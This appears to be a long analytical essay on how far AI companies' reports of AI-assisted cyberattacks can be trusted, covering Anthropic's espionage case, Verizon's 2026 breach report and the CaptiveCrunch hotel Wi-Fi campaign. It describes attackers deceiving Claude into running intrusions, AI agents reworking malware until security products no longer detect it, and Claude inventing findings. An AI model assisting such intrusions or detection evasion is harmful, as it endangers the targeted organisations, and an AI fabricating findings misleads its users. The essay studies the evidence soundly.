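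The two senators, who are from opposing parties, asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether there was any evidence that the group had attacked American agencies or contractors. These questions are more informative than their summary, because the senators evidently didn't have the answers three weeks after the announcement. They asked for a reply by 9 January 2026. A reply could have corroborated the attribution if it drew on the government's own intelligence, but not if it only summarised Anthropic's briefing.

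Graham, not Amodei, represented Anthropic at the December hearing. He testified under oath, which makes a deliberate lie riskier but doesn't prevent an honest misreading of logs. Representative Josh Brecheen asked him which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, and Graham couldn't name one. Representative Dale Strong asked how much the department and its cybersecurity agency could see when criminals misuse AI tools, and Graham wasn't familiar with the details. His answers don't show that the agencies knew nothing, because he also testified that Anthropic had coordinated with the authorities, and an expert on AI models may not be the person who handles that contact.

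Several speakers restated the case more strongly than Anthropic had. Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction". The biggest change concerned the location of the targets:

- In November, Anthropic wrote of companies and of government agencies "across multiple countries".
- On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst asked whether American agencies were among them.
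- On 17 December, Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies".
- At the same hearing, the written testimony of Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, described "multiple targets across the United States" and cited Anthropic's report.
- Representative Seth Magaziner then said that China had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country".
- Lee's article about the hearing put the number at "approximately 30 US targets".

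Some of the global companies may well be American, so Coates and Magaziner could be partly right. But the report that Coates cited doesn't place any target in the United States, and Graham's description doesn't fit 30 American companies. Coates, an investor, Magaziner, a congressman, and Lee, a security trainer, all agreed on a point for which Anthropic had published no evidence. Magaziner used that claim to argue against selling advanced chips to China.

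### The critics, and how doubt also echoed

Security researchers began to question the report almost immediately. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted two of them. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought the lack of indicators suggested that Anthropic didn't "want to be called out", and Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also quoted Beaumont, along with Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group.

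These doubts were less independent of one another than they looked. Beaumont's post began by endorsing the assessment of another critic, Jeremy Kirk. BleepingComputer quoted the endorsement but didn't explain Kirk's assessment, so its readers saw two critics but only Beaumont's reasoning. Beaumont then appeared in Ars Technica too, and the AI Incident Database filed both articles. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* included the words "cybersecurity critics are sceptical". A reader of all three publications could easily think that many experts had raised doubts, but much of the published criticism came from a few people reacting to the same 13-page report.

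None of the quoted critics claimed to have seen the logs or a victim's systems, so their objections are arguments about whether Anthropic's account is plausible and complete. The objections need separate answers because they concern different claims in that account.

Beaumont was right that outsiders couldn't check the account without indicators, but his explanation for their absence is only one possibility. Graham later testified that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including rival AI companies. Sharing them privately is normal, but it doesn't help the public check the account. Beaumont also pointed out that the attackers used existing open-source tools, which defenders can already detect. If so, file hashes of those tools would have been nearly useless for identifying this group, because thousands of legitimate testers use them too,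 though network addresses would have been more useful. Anthropic doesn't withhold indicators as a rule, since it published them in its September 2026 report on Midnight Blizzard.

Tentler doubted that attackers could get such good results from a model that frustrates everyone else. "Why do the models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time", he asked. But the 80 to 90% figure was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Anthropic reported that most of the attempted intrusions failed and that Claude invented some of its findings, which is closer to Tentler's own experience.

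Some evidence that Anthropic's claim was plausible came from other sources. Coates told the House about a study by Stanford and other researchers in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82% of its findings were valid. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which made it even harder to argue that models can't do this kind of work, though those were later models. This evidence makes Anthropic's claim more likely independently of its report, but it can't show that this particular group did what Anthropic described.

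Other critics questioned the importance of the case. Ars Technica asked what good the automation was if only a small number of attacks succeeded, and whether human hackers would have done better. Anthropic had no comparison group, so it published nothing that would answer this. Beaumont said the attackers weren't "inventing something new", and Anthropic agreed, at least about their techniques; Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether it matters that a model can run old methods in sequence with little supervision.

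The charge of marketing has some merit. The report recommends that defenders adopt AI, which Anthropic sells, and Graham used the case to argue for government testing of models and limits on chip exports to China, both of which Anthropic wanted. Anthropic therefore had reasons to emphasise how advanced the attack was and that it was the first of its kind. It had less reason to invent the attack, because the story also involves a foreign intelligence operation deceiving Claude and using it for up to two weeks before anyone noticed. The commercial motive is therefore a stronger reason to doubt "first" and "80 to 90%" than to doubt that somebody misused Claude.

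### Who could confirm it

Sharma's statement that nobody had publicly confirmed the attribution covers only one of the report's claims, and only the period before he wrote. Guru and colleagues' June 2026 account mentions no victim or government that had backed up Anthropic's findings. They had good reason to mention one if they were free to do so, so the omission suggests that there was still no public confirmation.

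A victim could compare its server logs with the June account and confirm that someone had exploited its web server, taken its keys and copied its records, but it probably couldn't confirm that Claude was involved. An intelligence agency might know who operated the hidden network.

A rival AI company could confirm part of the report. If it searched its own logs for Anthropic's indicators and found the same people at work, it would have new evidence that the group existed and used AI. But it would still have started from Anthropic's leads, as OpenAI started from Microsoft's in 2024, and it couldn't see what Claude had done. To check the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, an outsider would have to examine Anthropic's own records.

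## What does a provider's data prove when another organisation publishes it?

A provider's data proves no more in another organisation's report than in the provider's own, unless the other organisation checks it or adds evidence. In May 2026, the American telecommunications company Verizon published its annual study of data breaches, which included figures from Anthropic on attackers' use of AI. Anthropic published nearly the same figures itself two weeks later. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* calls the study "practically required reading" for corporate security chiefs. Several headlines turned another of the study's findings, about software flaws, into a claim about AI.

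### Two kinds of data in one report

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Over 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, meaning that someone unauthorised obtained data. Almost a hundred contributors supplied cases, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Verizon records every case in a common vocabulary for who acted, what they did, what they attacked and what harm followed.

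This data shows how attackers got in. They began by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches that Verizon analysed for this question, up from 20% a year earlier, and by using stolen passwords or other credentials in 13%, down from 22%. But such cases rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Verizon itself asked whether attackers' use of AI would "even be notable or visible" to the organisations under attack.

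Anthropic gave the publishing organisation data on 793 "threat actors" it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, to classify what each actor asked Claude for. The median actor had sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with as many as 40 or 50.

In the body of the report, Verizon explained where this data came from. It also thanked Kyla Guru and Jacob Klein, two of the three people who wrote Anthropic's own study, as research partners. But the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) describes what "the median threat actor" did with AI without mentioning Anthropic beside the figure. It does mention the report's hundred contributors and says the breadth of its data sets the report apart from those of single vendors, although the figures on attackers' use of AI came from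 one vendor.

### How Anthropic made the data

Verizon's "median threat actor" is the median among Claude users whom Anthropic caught and who left a detailed record. Guru and colleagues described the method in June 2026. The data exclude attackers whom Anthropic's automated systems and investigators did not notice. From the accounts it banned, Anthropic then selected those with enough detail to identify techniques. This probably raises the median, because a user who asked one malicious question and left would probably have been excluded, while one who spent weeks building malware would have been kept.

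Anthropic next produced a summary of each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries. The count would miss any technique left out of a summary, and would wrongly include techniques from a training exercise if the summary described it as an attack. The study gives no error rate for either step.

The choice of catalogue also limits what the data can show. All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but Guru and colleagues wrote that the most dangerous behaviour, such as an AI agent running a whole attack, has no category yet. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. That may well be right, but data sorted into a list of known techniques could hardly have shown anything else. Verizon partly acknowledged this by explaining that "rare" techniques in its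 analysis were rare entries in the catalogue, not new techniques.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat the user poses, up to 35 how far the model could help, and up to 30 the actual or potential harm. Claude graded the users' technical sophistication, which counts towards the first part, so Anthropic was using the model to interpret evidence of the model's own misuse, as in the November 2025 case. These grades seem to have little effect on the ranking. When Anthropic removed them, the six highest-scoring actors stayed in the same order, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. This doesn't test the rest of the score, which relies partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers. Anthropic added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a user who had written working malware would still score highly without a known victim.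 Guru and colleagues warned that the scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### Why the two publications agree

The two accounts of the data look like this:

| | Verizon | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group studied | 793 "unique threat actors" | 832 accounts |
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Who classified the activity | Anthropic | Anthropic |
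| Median techniques per actor | About 15 | 16 |
| Observations of techniques | 9,897 | 13,873 |
| Risk | Under 1% high or critical | Share at medium or above rose from 33% to 56% |

Guru and colleagues explained the resemblance between the two studies in a footnote. Anthropic had given Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data, then extended the analysis to 12 months for its own study. If the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study include all 793 in Verizon's, Anthropic added only 39.

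Adding 39 accounts to the original 793 could hardly have changed the median number of techniques. In a ranking of the original accounts by number of techniques, the median is the 397th. Even if all 39 new accounts ranked at one end, the median would move by only about 20 places, so it had to lie between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the original group.

The medians would have agreed even if they were wrong. Suppose Anthropic's summaries had listed, for every account, five techniques that the user never asked about. The correct medians would then be about 10 and 11, but the two publications would still have reported 15 and 16. The agreement was about equally likely whether or not the classification was accurate, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

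Verizon referred to "unique threat actors", while Anthropic referred to accounts, and one person can have many accounts. The malware developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case used a new account for each conversation. Unless Anthropic linked such accounts, it would have counted someone like him many times, and each of his accounts would have shown few techniques.

The number of observations also grew by 3,976, or about 102 for each of the 39 extra accounts, which is implausible when the median is 16 per account. Verizon's smaller number comes from its analysis of how common the techniques are. That analysis may have left out some observations, or Anthropic may have reclassified the accounts. Neither publication explains the gap.

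Verizon stressed that 99% of the actors were at low or medium risk, while Anthropic stressed that many more of them were reaching medium risk. Both statements can be true of the same accounts, though readers could mistake them for a disagreement between two experts. Anthropic acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise in actors reaching medium risk.

Anthropic posted the study on two of its websites and released a shorter announcement with some of the same numbers. Someone searching for evidence on how attackers use AI could find these three pages, Verizon's report and the report's executive summary, and have five documents about one set of banned accounts.

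### What Verizon added

Verizon's most useful contribution was to compare Anthropic's data with its own data on breaches. In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. If AI had made phishing much more effective, the share of breaches that began with phishing should have grown, but in Verizon's data it stayed at 16%. Verizon suggested that AI might not be making these attacks more successful against organisations.

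Verizon's breach records add new evidence from a different vantage point, but it is fairly weak. They overlap with Anthropic's data for only about eight months, and phishing could cause more breaches without its share rising if the total also grew. Verizon also noted that its report doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where AI-written messages might work better. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic classified its accounts correctly, because the breach records don't identify which emails Claude helped to write.

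Verizon also measured how unusual the techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists for each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon did this analysis itself, but it relied on Anthropic's classifications. It apparently received Anthropic's results and not the prompts, so it would have had little chance to catch prompts that Anthropic had misread.

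Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking into systems, and it started 31% of the breaches. This similarity is a coincidence that could mislead a careful reader. The first figure describes roughly 270 observations of what people asked Claude about, and the second describes roughly 6,200 breaches, so even an exact match would not make them better evidence for each other.

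Verizon had another connection with Anthropic. In *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that Verizon belongs to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defence. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, called the membership notable given the report's findings. There is no sign that it affected the numbers, and in places Verizon interpreted them more cautiously than Anthropic did. But Verizon's decision to publish Anthropic's data is weaker evidence of the data's quality than the same decision by a company with no ties to Anthropic would be. Shepardson mentioned Glasswing and, separately, reported that attackers typically used AI for 15 techniques, but he didn't tell readers that this figure came from Anthropic.

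### How 31% of breaches became AI breaches

Verizon's finding about software flaws changed within three days:

- On 19 May, Verizon's report stated that exploitation of vulnerabilities, as the way into a network, "has risen to 31%". The sentence doesn't mention AI.
- The same day, the company's press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), announced that 31% of all breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". It added that AI was shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours".
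- Also on 19 May, Shepardson's story opened with the words "AI-detected vulnerabilities surpassed incidents of stolen credentials". An update from Reuters that day kept the sentence. CNA in Singapore published it, as did the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) on 20 May.
- By 22 May, the security news site Hackread had published an article whose headline was *Verizon DBIR*, followed by "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". The article itself gave the finding correctly.
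- On 21 May, China Daily's *AI-related data breaches are surging, report finds* (2026) carried what appears to be a later version of the Reuters story. It reported that hackers were increasingly using AI to find flaws and, separately, that 31% of breaches began with vulnerability exploitation.
- On 22 May, Thailand's computer emergency response team published ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a title that continues "in 31% of Recent Data Breaches". The text below gives the finding correctly. Its only listed source is Hackread.

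Verizon's press release probably explains the Reuters sentence. Verizon wrote, in a single sentence, that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news" and that exploiting vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials. Shepardson's opening for Reuters combines the two claims. Hackread and ThaiCERT made a slightly different mistake. Verizon mentioned AI as background to its finding, but they presented it as part of what Verizon had counted.

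Verizon's breach data offers little support for the idea that AI found the flaws. Of the known flaws that attackers exploited almost daily, 80% were in the public register before 2024. The report also suggests other reasons for the rise. The median organisation had to fix 16 flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, up from 11, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon had also begun collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have changed the mix of cases. Stolen credentials fell to 13%, but would have fallen only to 16% if Verizon hadn't started counting some of those cases as pretexting, a type of deception.

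Attackers could have used AI in many of the breaches that began with a software flaw, and in many that began with a phishing email. The real share of breaches involving AI could therefore be above or below Verizon's figure of 31%.

Nobody seems to have corrected the mistaken versions publicly. China Daily's text suggests that Reuters rewrote its opening, but the copies at CNA and CGTN kept the old one. Neither those copies nor the Hackread and ThaiCERT articles have a correction notice. In both cases, the article under the headline gives the right number with the right meaning, so these two errors mainly affect people who see only a headline or a list of search results.

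The error also spread to article text. AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog, wrote that one in three confirmed breaches "now involves an AI-assisted technique". It credited both Verizon and Reuters, although Verizon had never measured this and Reuters was only reporting on Verizon. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation used the headline *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds*.

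Other outlets avoided the mistake. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* reported the 31% correctly from much the same material, and heise online's *Verizon says attacks via weak spots outnumber those using stolen credentials* did not add AI to the finding. On publication day, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by the blogger jcmunera (2026), urged people to read the data "carefully rather than reflexively".

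A later statistic could make the false version look confirmed. In July, IBM (2026) announced that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", 56% more than the year before. Verizon hadn't claimed that "31% of breaches involved AI", but someone who remembered it that way might think two large companies roughly agreed. IBM's figure has to be assessed separately, and it depends heavily on how IBM decided which breaches to count.

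Verizon's own web page for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* also misstated the median of 15 techniques, listing it as "15%" above the words "different attack techniques are now being bolstered by generative AI". The percent sign is probably a design error, since every number in that row has one. Security Magazine then reported that AI was enhancing "15 various attack techniques". Both versions give a typical user's total as the total for all attackers. Anthropic's study found 482 different techniques, so treating 15 as the total made attackers' use of AI seem much narrower than it was.

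### Can an established report improve a provider's data?

An established report can improve a provider's data, and Verizon's did so in some ways. Verizon had doubted in earlier years that attackers' use of AI would have a measurable effect on breaches, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the effect. It pointed out that actors who used 40 or 50 techniques were extreme cases. It also compared Anthropic's accounts with thousands of breaches, which Anthropic couldn't have done alone.

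Common definitions could be even more valuable if other providers used them too. If OpenAI and Google classified their banned accounts by the same rules and gave Verizon the results, readers could see whether phishing is as common among attackers who use other models, or only among those whom Anthropic catches. Similar results from all three companies would be evidence about attackers, though a bad classification rule or similar detection systems could still distort all of the results.

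A report's reputation applies equally to everything in it. A contributor to National Law Review's *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Highlights* (2026) follows the series because it "confirms what we are seeing in the field". That is reasonable for the ransomware figures, which draw on data from many contributors. In Hackread's article, an executive at the security company Merlin Group said that Verizon's report "confirms" that AI has cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from months to hours. The claim matches the press release, but the part of the report that uses Anthropic's data doesn't measure exploitation times.

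A few additions would show readers how far Verizon depended on Anthropic. The executive summary could have put "793 accounts, banned and classified by Anthropic" next to the median of 15. Verizon could also have stated whether its staff saw any prompts or summaries, and whether they classified a sample themselves to check Anthropic's classifications. The report should have mentioned Project Glasswing beside the acknowledgements. Anthropic's footnote about the shared data was helpful, but it appeared two weeks after Verizon's report, in a document that most of Verizon's readers will never open. Verizon could link to it from its own page.

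Verizon's rule against distortion lets anyone quote its statistics if they name the report and don't modify the content, and requires review of paraphrases. The rule couldn't prevent the first change here, because Verizon made it in its own press release. If the release had stated that the 31% didn't measure attackers' use of AI, journalists would have been less likely to report that it did.

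## Did Microsoft, ReliaQuest and Anthropic confirm one another in 2026?

The three companies confirmed one another only partly. ReliaQuest, a security firm, and Microsoft each had their own evidence that hackers had taken over hotel Wi-Fi networks, and Microsoft and Anthropic each had some evidence that the hackers used AI. But Microsoft and Anthropic were in contact before either published, so their agreement on who the hackers were and how much of the work AI did may come from a single body of evidence.

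### One campaign, three reports

The hackers took control of the equipment that runs guest Wi-Fi in hotels, conference centres and similar places. Microsoft named the campaign CaptiveCrunch, probably after the *captive portal*, the sign-in page that guests see first. When a guest's laptop tried to reach a genuine website, the equipment could send it to the hackers' servers instead. Some guests then saw a fake Microsoft 365 page or a request that, if approved, gave the hackers access to their account. Others saw a fake software update that installed spyware.

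The reports came out in this order:

- On 23 July 2026, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026), in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, described the campaign for ReliaQuest. They had found hijacked equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and dated the activity to at least June.
- On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) traced the tampering back to early May. It blamed a group it calls Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, the hackers whom the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.
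- On 10 September, Anthropic described a Claude user or team that it calls GTG-20006. The hotel attacks were one operation among several, which also included taking over WhatsApp accounts and stealing designs from drone manufacturers.

The companies may not have discovered the activity in the order they published, and the last to publish could have been the first to know. Microsoft dated other phishing by Storm-2945 to February. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it doesn't give the date when Anthropic first noticed GTG-20006.

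### How to read an acknowledgement

Microsoft credited ReliaQuest with reporting part of the activity and thanked "our partners at Anthropic and OpenAI" for their collaboration and support during the investigation. Anthropic referred its readers to Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report and wrote that its own attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Anthropic didn't mention any work with Microsoft in its account of the case. In the introduction, it wrote only that it had shared intelligence with unnamed industry partners.

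Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks is the only one that Anthropic named. Even so, someone who read only Anthropic's text would probably conclude that other investigators had already identified the hackers, that Microsoft had separately documented the hotel attacks, and that Anthropic had then reached the same answer from its own logs. That reader would count at least two sources, or three if "public reporting" means somebody other than Microsoft. If Anthropic had helped Microsoft reach its attribution in July, then in September it was citing a conclusion it had helped to produce. Neither company wrote that this happened, but nothing in the two reports rules it out.

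Anthropic compared the operator's methods and targets only with Russian state espionage in general, and pointed to public reporting for the name Midnight Blizzard. Press coverage left out this distinction. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a copy of the Reuters story, describes a group whose "tradecraft was consistent with" Midnight Blizzard. CyberScoop wrote of actions "matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard". Readers of either article would think that Anthropic had made the more specific comparison itself.

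An acknowledgement is good evidence that two organisations were in contact, but it doesn't establish what they told each other. Perhaps Anthropic noticed the accounts first and told Microsoft which servers the hackers were using. Microsoft's malware samples would still be new evidence, because Microsoft had to find them, but its general statement about AI would repeat what Anthropic had told it. Or perhaps Microsoft came first and Anthropic searched for accounts connected to Microsoft's leads, as OpenAI did before the February 2024 disclosure. In that case Anthropic's logs would be new evidence about AI, but its attribution would come from Microsoft. The two companies could also have investigated separately and compared results shortly before 31 July. More of their evidence would then be independent, although each might have dropped findings that the other disputed.

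Microsoft's thanks to Anthropic should also give an analyst more reason to suspect that Microsoft copied its claims about AI, but should hardly change his view of its claims about the hotel networks. Anthropic could have told Microsoft what the hackers typed into Claude, but it could hardly have supplied records of hotel guests' traffic, which doesn't pass through its servers. If the analyst discounted everything Microsoft wrote, he would lose good evidence about the hotels.

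OpenAI's role is harder to guess because Microsoft didn't name any model that the hackers used. OpenAI might have found the same people in its own logs, which would be evidence of AI use from a second provider. Or it might have searched and found nothing, and Microsoft could still have thanked it for searching. The Insider's *Hackers linked to Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Service intercepted hotel Wi-Fi worldwide* (2026) reported that both AI companies "assisted Microsoft with the investigation", which a reader could take to mean that both supplied evidence.

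ReliaQuest thanked nobody, but that is weak evidence that it worked alone. Anthropic didn't thank Microsoft in its account of the case either, although the two companies had certainly been in contact.

### The claims compared

The table shows what each organisation published on each component claim. "Possibly shared" means the organisation may have relied on evidence or conclusions from one of the others. The last column gives an estimate of how many separate bodies of evidence support the claim.

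| Component claim | ReliaQuest | Microsoft | Anthropic | Separate bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers hijacked the networks | Own evidence | Own evidence | Possibly shared | Two, perhaps three |
| They delivered malware | Silent | Own evidence | Own evidence that they built and staged it | Probably two |
| Russian foreign intelligence was responsible | Silent (noted a resemblance to another Russian group) | Own evidence for the link to Midnight Blizzard; relay for the link to the SVR | Possibly shared | Perhaps one |
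| The hackers used AI | Silent | Own evidence from one script; possibly shared for the broader statement | Own evidence | Two, one of them weak |
| AI did a large share of the work | Silent | Possibly shared | Own evidence | Perhaps one |

ReliaQuest did not mention malware, but that is only weak evidence that the hackers delivered none. Capraro and colleagues described attacks that stole accounts without touching the victim's device, and Microsoft later wrote that these attacks were only part of the activity.

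### What the technical traces have in common

Capraro and colleagues at ReliaQuest published eight indicators of compromise: four web domains, three network addresses, and the email address that the hackers had used to register the domains. Microsoft's list of twelve includes seven of these, all but the email address, and adds three more network addresses and the hashes of two malicious files.

With an overlap of seven out of eight, the two companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign. The overlap may also be a sign of copying, since the two leading vendors in the 2020 comparison had so little in common, even on groups they both claimed to track. Microsoft published its list eight days after ReliaQuest's and cited the earlier report.

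Microsoft gave a "first seen" date for every indicator. Of the seven indicators it shares with ReliaQuest, six have dates before ReliaQuest's post, the earliest being 28 April, and the seventh is dated 23 July, the day of the post. If the dates come from Microsoft's own records, Microsoft had its own data on the hackers' servers, but the dates don't show when it recognised what the data meant. Microsoft could have read a suspicious address in ReliaQuest's report, searched its stored records and found that the address had appeared earlier. In that case ReliaQuest would have supplied the lead, and Microsoft would still have added new evidence. Microsoft's five extra indicators also have dates before 23 July, and ReliaQuest's published list can't have been their source.

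The link between Microsoft's report and Anthropic's depends more on names and behaviour. According to Microsoft, the hackers' main spying program installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service", and their control panel was titled "CloudSync Console". Microsoft calls the program CornFlake. Anthropic listed five pieces of Windows malware, including CloudSyncSvc ("Svc" is a common abbreviation of "service"). If Anthropic had copied from Microsoft, it would more likely have written CornFlake. The different spelling suggests that Anthropic saw the name in the hackers' files or prompts.

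The name isn't very distinctive, though, because many genuine programs synchronise files with the cloud. That makes it a good disguise but weaker evidence than an unusual name would be. Suppose that one in 50 unrelated sets of hacking tools used a similar name, and that the names would always match if the tools were the same. A match would then have a likelihood ratio of 50, which would raise the probability that the companies had found the same tools from 50% to 98%.

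Other details also match. Both companies described a tool that steals passwords saved in web browsers, and found that the malware kept Windows from receiving updates that would help it recognise new threats. Microsoft saw signs that the hackers might be targeting Android phones, and Anthropic later named malware for both Android phones and iPhones.

Some apparent matches between the reports are weaker evidence. Anthropic's list includes DarkSword, a tool for breaking into iPhones. *Russia is behind the recent hotel WiFi hacks*, from the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, reported that DarkSword had leaked online in March and that at least eight groups were using it, so finding it doesn't show which group was responsible. All three companies also described a control panel. ReliaQuest's panel managed the fake web pages, Microsoft's managed infected computers, and Anthropic's managed stolen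 accounts, so these may be two or three different panels.

The traces make it very likely that all three companies were writing about the same hackers. They are much weaker evidence on whether the companies worked independently. Either Microsoft or Anthropic could have told the other about the Cloud Sync name, and each could still have published it in its own spelling. One could also have given the other any network address that both list.

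### Microsoft's two statements about AI

Microsoft made one narrow statement about AI and one broad one. The narrow one concerns a password-stealing script that Microsoft calls ChocoShell. The script's author left comments throughout the code explaining each decision, including which of Microsoft's detection rules he was trying to avoid. Microsoft used its own evidence, the comments and the consistent style, to conclude that the author "might have leveraged AI-assisted code generation".

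Microsoft made the broad statement that Storm-2945 used AI "to support a significant portion of these operations" but gave no basis for it. Risky Bulletin called the statement the most interesting part of the report and complained that Microsoft hadn't explained how the hackers used AI.

The broad statement can't rest on the comments alone, because they come from one script and Microsoft wrote only that the script's author might have used AI. Microsoft also described the group's phishing since February as "AI-augmented", and February was five months before it first saw the copy of ChocoShell on its indicator list. It must have had other evidence, either its own or someone else's. Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs are obvious candidates, but Microsoft also sells access to AI models and could have had relevant logs itself.

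Readers can easily merge the two statements. CPO Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Hotel Wi-Fi Networks to Compromise Microsoft 365 Accounts* (2026) put them in one sentence and cited only the code comments as evidence. It also changed Microsoft's "might have" to "believes". Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals* kept them apart and reported the broad statement alongside Microsoft's thanks to Anthropic and OpenAI, which hints at where that statement may have come from.

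The script is independent of Anthropic's logs, but Microsoft's interpretation of it may not be. An analyst who had already heard from Anthropic that these hackers used Claude would be more likely to read the script's comments as AI-written. Microsoft could have tested for this bias by showing the script to analysts who knew nothing about the case.

The content of the comments fits Anthropic's account. Anthropic found that the group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. That process could well produce a script with notes about particular detection rules. But a person writing Windows malware would have the same rules in mind, so the match is only weak evidence.

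Anthropic's evidence that the hackers used AI is much stronger. Drawing on its own records, Anthropic reported that they used Claude to modify malware and used AI to research targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The ChocoShell comments also support the claim, but less strongly.

Anthropic and Microsoft agree on how much of the work AI did partly because both were vague. Anthropic wrote that the hackers used AI "at every point in their operations", which Reuters softened to "nearly every stage". That phrase describes how widely the hackers used AI, and it would be true even if they had asked only one question at each stage. Anthropic added that the workflows automated much of the operation and that the human mainly stepped in to refine them, but it gave no percentage, although its November 2025 report had. Microsoft's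 "significant portion" could refer to hours of work, stages of the attack or number of victims. Almost any result would have fitted both descriptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, even if Microsoft had evidence of its own.

### Why it helps that ReliaQuest disagreed

ReliaQuest thought the hotel attacks resembled the work of a different Russian group, APT28, and compared them with the group's FrostArmada router campaign. APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, belongs to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, not the SVR. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (April 2026) had described the group's attacks on home and small-office routers.

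Capraro and colleagues did not attribute the hotel attacks to APT28, however. They had found similar methods but no shared servers or code. Among the differences they listed, the FrostArmada hackers had chosen which traffic to redirect, while the hotel hackers redirected everything, which suggested a less skilled or less careful group.

Press coverage didn't always keep this caution. CyberInsider's *Hackers use DNS poisoning on hotel Wi-Fi to steal Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026) reported correctly that the researchers had "stopped short" of blaming APT28. But Lagonsin's headline, *APT28-linked campaign hijacks hotel Wi-Fi for logins* (2026), made the link sound established. CPO Magazine also dropped the qualification, writing after Microsoft's report that ReliaQuest had described "a similar campaign linked to APT28". This suggested that two Russian agencies had each run a hotel campaign,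 which the seven shared indicators make very unlikely.

CPO Magazine also said ReliaQuest had identified airports and universities as popular targets, but ReliaQuest had written only that networks there were open to the same kind of attack. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* (2026) handled the two reports better, keeping ReliaQuest's wording about resemblance and noting that Microsoft had not named the affected countries or given a total number of victims.

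The disagreement about attribution is useful evidence that ReliaQuest did its own work. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that ReliaQuest hadn't seen Microsoft's conclusions before it published. The chance that it would discuss a resemblance to APT28 and never mention Midnight Blizzard might be 5% if it had seen them, and 40% if it hadn't, because hijacked routers were then closely associated with APT28. The likelihood ratio of 8 raises the analyst's probability from 50% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement clearly makes it more likely that ReliaQuest reached its view independently. The analyst can then give more weight to the points on which the two companies agree, such as the hijacked networks.

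Disagreement helps in this way only when each side gives reasons drawn from its own data, because a firm with no data could contradict a competitor just to get attention.

ReliaQuest's doubts also support Microsoft's conclusion that Forest Blizzard was not the culprit, despite the similarity Microsoft acknowledged. The differences ReliaQuest had published eight days earlier are what one would expect if another group had carried out the attacks. They do not help show that Microsoft was right to name Midnight Blizzard instead.

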